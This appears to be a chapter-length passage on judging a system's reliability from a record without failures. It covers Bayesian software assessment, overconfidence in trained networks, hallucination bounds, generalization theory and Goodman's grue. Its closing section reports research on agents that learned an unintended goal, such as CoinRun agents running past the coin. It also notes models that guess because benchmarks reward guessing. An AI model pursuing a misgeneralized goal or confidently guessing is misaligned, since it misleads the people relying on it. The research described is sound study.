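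The worst case is even less helpful when the question is whether the system is fault-free. A faulty system might fail so rarely that no feasible number of tests would reveal it, and then the posterior probability of a fault-free system stays at t. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor add a belief about how likely the system is to be faulty but fail less often than some stated rate. Suppose the company assigns a 50% probability to the system being fault-free, 10% to a positive failure rate below one in 1,000, and 40% to anything worse. After 3,000 clean tests, the probability that the system is fault-free is at least about 81%. More clean tests can't raise that guaranteed minimum above about 83%, because the 10% may all belong to systems that hardly ever fail.

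Zhao and colleagues consider such results too conservative to be of much practical use. They suggest that assessors examine the priors that produce these results and discard any they find unbelievable. Assessors must do this before seeing the test results, or they may be tempted to discard priors that give unwelcome answers.

### Failures and correlated tests

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) generalize Strigini and Povyakalo's result. Their assessor can divide the possible failure rates into any number of ranges and state a probability for each, and the record can include failures.

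Salako and Muhammad measure how much a full prior adds to the beliefs that an assessor has actually stated. With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough for 99% confidence that the next 46 will also be free of failures. They then keep only three facts about that prior: the probabilities it gives to failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. Under the worst prior consistent with those three probabilities, the assessor needs 46,861 failure-free demands, about ten times as many, so most of the earlier confidence came from the uniform prior's exact shape.

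A single failure proves that the system is not fault-free. If the assessor has stated only t, the worst case is then a system that nearly always fails, so the guaranteed chance of future success drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as realistic, because engineers normally withdraw a supposedly faultless product when it fails and look for the fault. Salako and Muhammad add that an assessor can avoid this drop by having evidence beforehand that the system is very reliable even if it is not perfect.

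All these calculations assume that tests are independent. Salako and Xingyu Zhao replaced this assumption with a model that has one extra number, the chance that the system fails a test if it failed the previous one. When this chance equals the overall failure rate, the tests are independent. When it is higher, failures cluster, and so do successes. Suppose a system fails one test in 1,000 overall, but half of its failures are followed by another. It has a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, compared with 5% if the tests were independent.

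A calculation shows why Salako warns against ignoring even slight correlations. If the tests are independent, a system that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 0.0045% chance of passing 10,000 of them. If an assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the tests are so alike that passing one means passing them all, the system's chance of passing all 10,000 rises to about 1%, and more tests of the same kind cannot lower it much.

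*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* finds that in some scenarios an assessor should have less confidence after no failures than after a few. This is because a few isolated failures are evidence that outcomes do not come in long runs, while an unbroken series of successes might be one such run.

### Where a prior for fault-freeness could come from

The main objection to this approach is that it replaces one unsupported number with another. If the company has only 3,000 tests and wants 90% confidence that the system will handle a million requests without failing, it needs a prior probability of nearly 90% that the system never fails, and the tests cannot justify that prior.

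Haldane's prior of 11/12 for the primula was well supported, because it came from counting chromosomes and from an accepted theory of how they are inherited. For software, Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two sources of support. One is the success of earlier products built by the same process, which Littlewood and Strigini had also proposed. The other is experience of what share of faults an organization's checks catch. For example, if programs of a certain kind contain ten faults on average before checking, and the checks catch 99% of them, an average of 0.1 faults per program remains. If faults occur independently, about 90% of such programs have none after checking.

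Both arguments rely on past cases, and Jeffreys had already found a difficulty with this in an older proposal by the statistician Karl Pearson. Pearson wanted to base confidence in a new regularity on the number of earlier regularities that had held. Jeffreys thought this important, and agreed that if half of the cases examined so far had turned out to follow a law, a new case deserved a prior of 1/2. But each earlier law was itself inferred from a finite number of observations, so someone who started from Laplace's prior would never have become confident of any of them. Likewise, nobody knows for certain that a company's earlier products were fault-free, only that they have been used for a long time without a known failure.

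Strigini and Povyakalo ask only for evidence that an earlier product's failure rate was probably very close to zero, which long use can provide. For a limited number of future uses, such a rate is nearly as good as zero. A system that fails once in 100 million cases has a 99% chance of handling the company's million requests without a failure. Strigini and Povyakalo concede that good data on how well development methods work are not widely available, so the approach may at first suit mainly organizations that keep careful records.

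This can work for simple software. Zhao and colleagues argue that a claim of perfection can be more believable than a claim of one failure in a billion hours. A design can be so simple that its makers had a real chance of getting it right, whereas someone who claims the tiny failure rate seems to admit that the system contains faults and must then persuade people that they almost never matter. A proof can strengthen the case for perfection. In 2009, for example, the developers of seL4, a small operating system core, published a computer-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The proof does not show that the specification is what users need, or that the hardware works, so t stays below one, but it gives an assessor a definite reason to set t high.

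There is much less reason to believe that a large neural network never fails. Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted in training, so nobody can point to a simple design that the makers probably got right. A proof would need an exact definition of failure for every possible input, and no such definition exists for much of what people want from a language model. Earlier language models also give reason for doubt, since testers have measured failure rates above zero in them. If all ten of a developer's earlier models had failures of the relevant kind, Laplace's rule gives the eleventh a one in 12 chance of having none.

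Many language models produce text by drawing each next piece at random from a distribution that gives every piece in their vocabulary some positive probability. Any forbidden answer then has a positive probability too, however tiny, so the failure rate cannot be exactly zero. Cromwell's rule allows t = 0 here, because this conclusion follows from the design. The argument no longer applies if developers exclude improbable pieces of text, but excluding them is no reason to think the model is fault-free. It is more useful to ask whether the failure rate is low enough for the planned number of uses, and the company would need separate evidence for that.

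The company may do better to look for freedom from faults in a different component. Zhao and colleagues describe safety systems with two channels, where an accident requires both to fail. One channel is complex and presumably has faults, while the other is simple enough to be perfect. Under an independence condition, the chance that both fail on a demand is at most the complex channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect.

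The company could add an ordinary program that blocks every reply containing a postal address. If the network leaks an address once in 1,000 requests and there is a 1% chance that the blocking program has a fault, the chance of a leak on any one request is at most one in 100,000. The chance that no address ever leaks is at least 99%, however the network behaves. But the system will also refuse some harmless requests, and the method works only for failures that a simple program can recognize. A simple program can recognize a leaked address, for example, but not bad medical advice.

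## How certain a learned system becomes when its data hold no exceptions

A learned system's design and training determine how much probability it assigns to an exception that its data never contained, whereas an assessor can choose a prior before looking at a clean record. Simple word-counting models follow the straight rule or Laplace's rule exactly. A neural network trained in the usual way on ten examples can assign almost no probability to an exception if training lasts long enough.

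### Counting words

Suppose the company fits a word-counting model to its old replies to customers. In them, "your parcel has" occurs ten times, always followed by "shipped". The usual way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which picks the probabilities that make the training text as probable as possible. The fitted model gives "shipped" a probability of 10/10 and every other word zero, as the straight rule would. If an employee then writes "your parcel has vanished", the model gives that sentence a probability of zero.

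Smoothing avoids this by adding a small number α to the count of every word in the vocabulary. If a word has followed the phrase k times out of n, and the vocabulary has V words, its probability becomes

(k + α)/(n + αV)

With α = 1, this is add-one, or Laplace, smoothing. If only two words could follow, "shipped" would get a probability of 11/12, the same as under the rule of succession. Real vocabularies are much larger, and the table assumes 10,000 words.

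| Method | "shipped" | All other words together |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 100% | 0% |
| Add 1 to each count | 0.11% | 99.89% |
| Add 0.0001 to each count | 90.9% | 9.1% |

Adding one to each count works badly here, because the 9,999 imaginary observations of other words far outnumber the ten real ones. Salmon objected that the result of Laplace's rule depends on how many outcomes the language distinguishes, and a large vocabulary makes this problem severe. Engineers therefore add a smaller α to each count, or also count what follows shorter phrases such as "parcel has" and "has".

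Some neural networks learn to smooth on their own. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial sequences in which each symbol depended on the few before it. When every sequence began with a start marker, the networks learned to use it as a source of imaginary counts. If the probabilities for different contexts were unrelated, their predictions matched those made with the best possible α. Without the marker, they combined counts from contexts that matched only partly. They had trained on many sequences from the same source, so their prior came from experience with similar problems, as Strigini and Povyakalo wanted for software.

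### Certainty from repetition

A classifier stores weights rather than counts. The simplest kind, logistic regression, multiplies its input by a weight w to get a score z, then converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training lowers the cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigned to the correct answer.

Suppose the data are ten successes with the same input, 1, so that the score is w. The loss on each example is ln(1 + e^(−w)). Every increase in w lowers this loss, so there is no best value at which training would stop. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes w in small steps that lower the total loss. If w starts at zero and each step is 0.1 times the slope of the total loss, the classifier's confidence in success is about 91% after ten steps, 99.9% after 1,000 and 99.9999% after a million.

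The evidence throughout training is the same ten successes, for which Laplace's rule gives 91.7%, but each new pass over them raises the system's confidence almost as if they were new evidence. A single failure among the ten would prevent this, because the training loss would then be lowest at a confidence of 90%, and further training would leave the confidence there.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved a general result for linearly separable data, where some weighted sum of the inputs classifies every training example correctly. Under gradient descent, the weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps t, and the training loss falls in proportion to 1/t. The classifier's confidence in its training labels therefore approaches one.

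Engineers still have a reason to continue training. Soudry and colleagues also proved that the dividing line between the classes slowly approaches the one with the widest margin on either side, which often classifies new examples better. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass over the data, its error rate on new photographs fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its average loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because it became more confident in its remaining mistakes. The average training loss at the end was 0.00003, equivalent to a typical probability of 99.997% for the correct label. If that figure were the network's reliability on new photographs, it would misclassify about one in 33,000, but it misclassified about one in eleven.

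Regularization limits the growth by adding a penalty for large weights. With a penalty of w²/2, the best weight for the ten successes is about 1.63, and longer training does not increase it. A Bayesian can interpret the penalty as a prior that makes large weights improbable.

| Learner | Chance of failure after 10 successes | After 3,000 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 0 |
| Laplace's rule | 1 in 12 | 1 in 3,002 |
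| Logistic regression, trained without end | approaches 0 | approaches 0 |
| Logistic regression with penalty | 1 in 6 | 1 in 485 |

The penalty restores the link between confidence and the amount of evidence, but its strength is a choice, like the choice of a prior.

Engineers can also stop training early. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) studies models with more weights than examples, trained on noisy data. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% probability are correct. The paper proves that gradient descent gives calibrated probabilities if it stops at a suitable time, but poorly calibrated ones if it runs indefinitely, even when the classifications are good.

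### Confidence far from the data

Training can also produce high confidence about inputs unlike any in the data. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a common type built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the score for every class is a linear function of the input.

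Hein and colleagues consider multiplying an input by larger and larger numbers. Beyond some distance, the input stays in one region, where the class scores change at constant rates. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between their scores grows without limit. If that gap grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, the network's confidence rises from 73% at a distance of 10 to 99.995% at a distance of 100, even if there are no training examples nearby.

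The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to photographs, whose pixel values have a maximum. But Hein and colleagues also found high-confidence predictions on images of noise. They reduced the number of such predictions by also training the network to give all classes equal probability on noise images. They also proved that another type of network, whose units respond only to inputs near the training examples, becomes uncertain far from those examples.

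In 2018 they thought it seemed impossible to prevent the problem without changing the design of ReLU networks. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changes the design by adding an extra class to the network's output, and proves that confidence in the original classes can then no longer become arbitrarily high. For ReLU networks, the extra class eventually dominates as the input moves away from the data. The 2018 result therefore applies to a particular design, not to neural networks in general. It also does not directly cover language models, because their inputs are sequences of tokens, or pieces of text, from a fixed list, and these cannot be scaled up the way numerical inputs can.

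### Items seen exactly once

A record can contain evidence about how much is missing from it. Suppose the company sorts its 3,000 test requests into types and finds 150 types that occurred exactly once. If it sets aside one request at random, the chance that none of the other 2,999 is of the same type is 150/3,000, or 5%. If the order of the requests makes no difference, the next request also has about a 5% chance of being of a new type, since the only change is that it is compared with 3,000 requests instead of 2,999.

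This is Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the probability of meeting something new, called the missing mass, as the share of observations whose type occurred only once. If the million later requests come from the same source as the tests, about 50,000 of them will be of types the company never tested.

The estimated chance of something new depends on how the company sorts its record. If the only types are success and failure, a record of 3,000 successes has no type that occurred exactly once, so the estimate is zero, as it is under the straight rule. Sorting the requests by content gives a useful warning, though it estimates the chance of an untested type of request, not the chance of a failure.

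### Errors learned from error-free text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use Good–Turing estimation to explain why language models state plausible falsehoods, or hallucinate. Their theorem is about base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training. They make these assumptions:

- The training text contains no errors, and there is only one way to write each fact.
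- Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a set of possible answers independently of all other questions. There is therefore no pattern to learn, as with people's birthdays.
- The text consists of N random examples of a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know", and the model later faces questions from the same distribution.

Let s be the share of the N examples that give the answer to a question answered only once in the text, and let E be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is at least

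s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces answers that it gives more than a certain probability and how often those answers appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small in base models because, if it were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the cross-entropy, and training would already have found that rescaling.

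If 20% of the examples are facts that appear once and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 18% for a text with 100 million examples. With a million examples the bound is about 8%, and with 3,000 it is below zero, so it rules out no error rate. The common summary that a model hallucinates on at least 20% of such facts is therefore an approximation for very large texts.

The bound uses the number of facts the model has seen once to estimate how many questions the text never answers. It does not mean that the model gets those facts wrong. If the text omits someone's birthday, the model has no reason to prefer one date, but it has learned from the text that people usually state a date rather than admit ignorance. A calibrated model that imitates the text therefore states a date and is nearly always wrong.

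Error-free training text contains no exceptions to the rule that statements are true. The theorem shows that a model trained on such text can still often make false statements, because one person's birthday is no evidence about another's. By contrast, thousands of examples of correct word order are evidence about the grammar of a new sentence.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) explains that one form of their bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough relative to the number of plausible statements missing from it, and that a further assumption removes this limit.

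None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a released product. A model that always answers "I don't know" never errs, although its δ is large. Developers also train base models further before release, which can change their calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training and less so afterwards.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of hallucination largely to how developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but not lower it. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to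 be right.

### Language models and coin flips

A coin's past flips are evidence about its next one, so researchers can show a language model a series of flips and compare the probability it gives to the next outcome with a Bayesian calculation. The model's weights stay fixed during this test, so it learns only from the text in its prompt.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested language models with up to about 12 billion weights. Before seeing any flips, all of them favoured heads. Models not trained to follow instructions gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt described a different bias. Three example flips improved the predictions considerably, but even 100 did not make them fully accurate.

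Gupta and colleagues also used a series of 100 flips in which the chance of heads changed halfway from 75% to 25%. An ordinary Bayesian update, which counts all flips equally, did not fit the models' predictions well. Multiplying all earlier counts by a factor γ before adding each new flip gave a better fit. The best value of γ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.33 for OLMoE, so each new flip reduced the influence of earlier flips by 12% in Llama and 67% in OLMoE.

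If this formula also held for a series without exceptions, a learner that forgets old evidence could become far more certain than one that remembers it. With γ = 0.88, the one imaginary tail that Laplace's rule adds to the record would fade along with the old flips, while new heads kept arriving. After 100 heads in a row, the estimated chance of tails would be about one in 2.8 million, compared with one in 102 under Laplace's rule. But Gupta and colleagues fitted γ to a series with many heads and tails, and a model might behave differently on one with only heads.

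Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence about outcomes that have not yet occurred in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They gave Qwen2.5 models random series of symbols and found that the models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian calculation than to maximum likelihood, especially for short series. After one example, the models left a probability of up to 68% for symbols they had not seen. With four possible symbols, Laplace's rule leaves 60% and maximum likelihood leaves 0%.

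Larger models can be less cautious than smaller ones. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion weights. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 50%. The larger models distinguished better between coins but often pushed their predictions too far towards 0% or 100%.

How far new data move a model's prediction shows how much evidence the model treats it as resting on, which the prediction alone does not reveal. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in nine models with 8 billion to 397 billion weights. Each model received 64 coin flips, either written out or summarized as counts, and then 16 new flips. For a Bayesian with a uniform prior, both forms should count as 64 observations. Across the models and two ways of asking, the written-out flips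 counted as 20 to 53 observations and the summaries as 9 to 151, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

The error largely disappeared when models reasoned in writing before answering. Three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and they then treated the 64 flips as 58 to 67 flips. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the flips a weight near 64 whether they were summarized or written out, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the written-out flips.

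These differences would matter for a record without failures. Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next trial fails after 64 successes is 1 in 66. A model that counted those successes as 20 would put the chance at 1 in 22, and one that counted them as 151 would put it at 1 in 153. But Li and colleagues and Samanta and colleagues used coins that landed both ways, so their results do not directly measure what a model predicts when it has seen no exceptions.

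### How often models guess

Outside such experiments, evidence about model confidence comes most often from tests of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) asks questions on more than 40 topics and lets models decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. When the test appeared in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

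In September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the highest accuracy, 67%, for Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion weights, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores though the models had not changed.

A model can therefore have a lower hallucination rate than another while knowing less and giving less reliable answers. Suppose one model answers 60% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest. Its hallucination rate is 50%, and 75% of the answers it gives are correct. Another model answers 10% correctly and guesses wrongly on a fifth of the rest. Its hallucination rate is 20%, but only 36% of the answers it gives are correct.

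The rate also shows little about how a model generalizes from a record without exceptions. It counts a wrong answer the same whether the model gave it a 30% or a 99% probability, and whether the model answers at all depends partly on whether training rewarded guessing. Most of the questions concern separate facts, not repeated cases of one regularity. A model could decline every question about obscure birthdays and still give a probability of almost 100% that a pattern it has seen ten times will continue.

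## Many rules fit the same record

A learner may become almost certain that a pattern will continue, but its examples usually fit many patterns that lead to different predictions for new cases. An assessor who sees a perfect record therefore needs to know how the learner arrived at its rule and which other rules would have produced the same record.

### Training data and fresh tests

Suppose 1,024 people each predict ten coin flips, and no two make the same prediction. Together they cover every possible sequence, so one of them is certain to get all ten right. Finding that person afterwards is therefore no evidence of skill. If someone had picked the same person before the flips, the chance of a perfect score by luck would have been 1 in 1,024.

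Training is like picking a winner after the results are in, because the algorithm searches many rules for one that fits the examples. If it searches a million rules that each fail on one case in 1,000, about 50,000 of them should fit every example in a set of 3,000.

The rule of three, or its general form ln(1/d)/m for a confidence level of 1 − d, gives a correct bound for a rule that someone fixed before seeing the m examples. Lecture notes from Princeton University describe a tempting mistake, which is to apply the same bound to a rule that the algorithm chose because it fits those examples.

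Another set of notes from Princeton University gives a valid argument for a finite set H containing |H| rules.

1. Call a rule bad if its error rate is above ε. Any particular bad rule fits all m random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm).
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The probability that some bad rule in H fits all the examples is therefore at most |H| × e^(−εm).
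3. If no bad rule fits, the algorithm cannot choose a bad rule that fits, whatever its method of choosing.
4. Setting |H| × e^(−εm) equal to d and solving for ε gives

ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/d))/m

With a probability of at least 1 − d, the chosen rule's error rate is no higher than this.

| Rules to choose from | 95% bound after 3,000 examples without an error | Examples needed for a bound of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
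| 1, fixed beforehand | 0.0010 | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0033 | about 9,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0056 | about 16,800 |
| 2^10,000 | 2.3, so no information | about 6.9 million |

The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so choosing among a million rules raises the bound less than one might expect. But 10,000 on-off switches can encode 2^10,000 rules, and a large neural network has billions of weights. The bound in the last row is useless for telling a good rule from a lucky one, but that does not show that the chosen rule is bad.

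Fresh tests avoid the problem. If the company finishes training its system and then runs 3,000 new tests from the same source, the bound is 0.001 no matter how many rules the training searched, because the rule was fixed before the tests began. Reusing the tests weakens the bound. If the company tries 20 versions on the same 3,000 tests and releases one that passes them all, the bound doubles to 0.002.

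### Bounds that favour simple rules

The argument above treats all the rules in H alike. Notes from the University of Washington instead divide the permitted error probability d unequally among them. Each rule h gets a share d × P(h), where the weights P(h) add up to no more than one and someone has fixed them before seeing the data. For a rule that fits every example, the bound becomes

(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d))/m

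A common choice is to give a rule the weight 2^(−L), where L is the length of its description in bits. After 3,000 examples without a failure, the bound on the error rate of a rule with a 20-bit description is about 0.0056, even if H contains 2^10,000 other rules. The bound is 0.024 for a 100-bit rule and exceeds one beyond about 4,300 bits.

Short rules get better bounds because there are few of them, so it is unlikely that any bad one fits the record by luck. This does not show that the world is simple, because a code that gave complicated rules the short descriptions would give those rules the better bounds.

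*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) concludes that statistical learning theory supports a preference for simple sets of rules, not for simple individual rules. It measures the simplicity of a set by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, rules like "every number above some threshold is positive" can label one number either way. They cannot label the lower of two numbers positive and the higher one negative, so their VC dimension is 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds. A learner needs fewer examples to find a rule close to the best in a set with a low VC dimension. But the best rule in a simple set may still be poor, so people have to use what they already know to choose a set that contains a good one.

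Weighted bounds have recently become informative for large networks. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) calculates them for Pythia, a family of open language models, and measures error as the cross-entropy loss in predicting the next token. In its worked example of a typical case, the model has one weight for every 20 tokens of training text, and each weight takes three bits to store. The average training loss is about 2, and the bound allows the loss on new tokens to be up to about 1.8 higher. A loss of 3.8 corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the correct token, compared with 14% in training and one in 50,000 for random guessing. The bound is informative despite the number of weights because the training text is much longer than the model's description.

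*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives much shorter descriptions. A "student" network is trained on samples it generates itself, and a "teacher" network, trained on real text, picks which samples to use. The description records only the teacher's picks, and anyone who has it can repeat the training and get the same student. Where the two networks already agree, a pick takes almost no information to record. The description takes around one bit per weight for models with 20 training tokens per weight, and fewer bits per weight as the models grow. At a fixed loss, larger models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its description grew and the bound was best after about one pass, as expected if later passes mostly added memorized detail.

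These bounds apply to the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) warns that they may not hold for the original, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their code describes the student, not the teacher. The bounds also limit the average loss over all tokens. The company wants to know whether its system leaks an address once in a million requests, but such a leak would hardly change that average.

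### No free lunch

All these bounds assume that the training examples and the new cases come from the same source. Without some assumption, no learning method has an advantage over any other. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved versions of this result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the example of someone who predicts each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the results of earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two in another three, and three in the last. If all eight histories are equally likely, every method is wrong half the time on average, including one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

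Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This average treats every history as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that the past is no guide to the future. Suppose the company assumed this about its system. Exactly two of the possible sequences of 3,001 results begin with 3,000 successes, and one of them ends in a failure, so the next request would have a 50% chance of failing, whatever the record. Laplace's uniform prior instead makes every *number* of successes equally likely. This gives an unbroken run far more probability than most mixed sequences, so a record of successes lowers the estimated chance of failure.

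Sterkenburg and Grünwald see no reason to accept Wolpert's assumption, and they defend a weaker theorem that does not need it. Under this theorem, every method that uses only data does badly in some situation where another method does well. Any such method must therefore favour some patterns over others.

They reply to the sceptic that many standard algorithms use a model as well as data. The user supplies the model, such as a set of candidate rules or a prior, and the algorithm's guarantee is relative to it. For example, suppose an algorithm picks, from a million candidate rules, the one with the fewest errors on 3,000 training examples. Its expected error rate is at most 4.8 percentage points above that of the best rule in the set, whatever source the examples come from. An algorithm that picks the rule with the *most* errors comes equally close to the worst rule. Someone who has a set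 of candidate rules therefore has good reason to prefer the first algorithm.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this reply answers Wolpert but not Hume. The user still has to justify the model, and any evidence for it will rest on earlier inferences from experience. They add that the reply fits deep learning less well, because the method and the model are hard to separate there. A large network can represent an enormous variety of rules, and details of its design and training determine which one it learns.

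### Green and grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even the instruction to expect more of the same is ambiguous. He called an object "grue" if someone observes it before a fixed time t and it is green, or if nobody observes it before t and it is blue. Every emerald observed before t is both green and grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the next emerald, first observed after t, would be green under one rule and blue under the other.

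The company has the same problem. Its 3,000 tests fit both the rule that the system never leaks an address and the rule that it leaks nothing in its first 3,000 cases and an address in every case after that. The record has a probability of one under both rules, so Bayesian updating leaves the odds between them unchanged. Three million clean tests would refute the second rule, but not a rule under which the leaks start after three million cases.

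Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a time.

Goodman's own solution was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many successful predictions and "grue" in almost none, so "green" is the better word to project into the future. But every successful prediction about green things before t would also have succeeded with "grue". Entrenchment reflects which words people happened to use, and like Hume's custom, it describes a habit without showing that the habit will lead to true predictions. It also helps little with an image classifier, which may pick up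 regularities that people have no word for.

Others choose the green rule for its simplicity, which depends on the language used to state it. "All emeralds are green" is shorter in English, where "grue" has to be defined, but the grue rule is shorter in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen". Sterkenburg's argument does not help choose between them either, because it compares the simplicity of sets of rules, and a set containing only the green rule is as simple as a set containing only the grue rule.

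The philosopher John Norton argues that background facts about the particular subject, rather than a general principle, justify each inductive inference. A few samples of the element bismuth are enough to establish its melting point, because samples of one element generally share such properties, but a few samples of wax are not, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. On this view, people may expect newly examined emeralds to be green because an emerald's colour comes from traces of metal in the crystal, and the chemistry does not depend on when somebody first looks.

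The usual objection is that people learned these background facts by induction too, so each inference needs an earlier one to support it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report the philosopher Samir Okasha's reply that this regress is less troubling than a single huge, untestable assumption about nature. They do not think his reply settles the matter, and it does not refute Hume. But Norton's account is the most useful of the three to an assessor, because it shows what kind of evidence to look for. If the company's engineers establish that the system has no access to a clock or a request counter and does not change with use, they have a specific reason to reject the rule that leaks begin after case 3,000.

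### Networks that pass the same tests

Rules less contrived than grue can also fit the same record and make different predictions. At the start of an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which each infected person infects others and D is how long a person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 a day and D is ten days, the growth rate is 0.2 a day. It is also 0.2 a day if β is 1.2 a day and D is one day. Early case counts cannot distinguish the two, but in a standard model about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values and 1.5% with the second.

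In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues used a similar example to introduce a study of neural networks. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on fresh tests from the same source as the training data. To see whether this happens in practice, they trained the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that determines such things as the initial weights.

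In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, their average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's score on ordinary photographs gave little indication of how well it would do on damaged ones compared with the others. Versions of a larger system, first trained on 300 million other images, were more accurate on both kinds of photograph, but their scores also varied more on damaged photographs than on ordinary ones.

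D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences elsewhere. Two networks for detecting eye disease gave almost equally well-calibrated probabilities on images from the four types of camera used in training, but differed clearly on images from a fifth type. The researchers also trained 100 versions of a language model to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions were about equally accurate, but some relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a version's gender associations and actual employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

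The classifiers had some failures on record, and pairs of them already disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs. The study still shows that fresh tests from the same source as the training data cannot reveal how a rule behaves on other kinds of input, even though they correct for the fact that training selected the rule.

### Agents that learn another goal

In some experiments with game-playing agents, two rules fitted the training record and the agent followed the wrong one. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward throughout training, so no one could tell from the agent's training record which it had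 learned to do.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. It gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. It did not know the order at the start, but a second player, the expert, often visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the expert and then usually got the order right at the first attempt.

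The researchers then replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it from one wrong sphere to the next and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe the reward it was losing. It still steered skilfully around obstacles. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck. Shah and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralization for failures like the first, in which a system keeps its skills but uses them for something its designers did not intend. Their definition concerns only behaviour, so it does not require the system to contain a goal or want anything.

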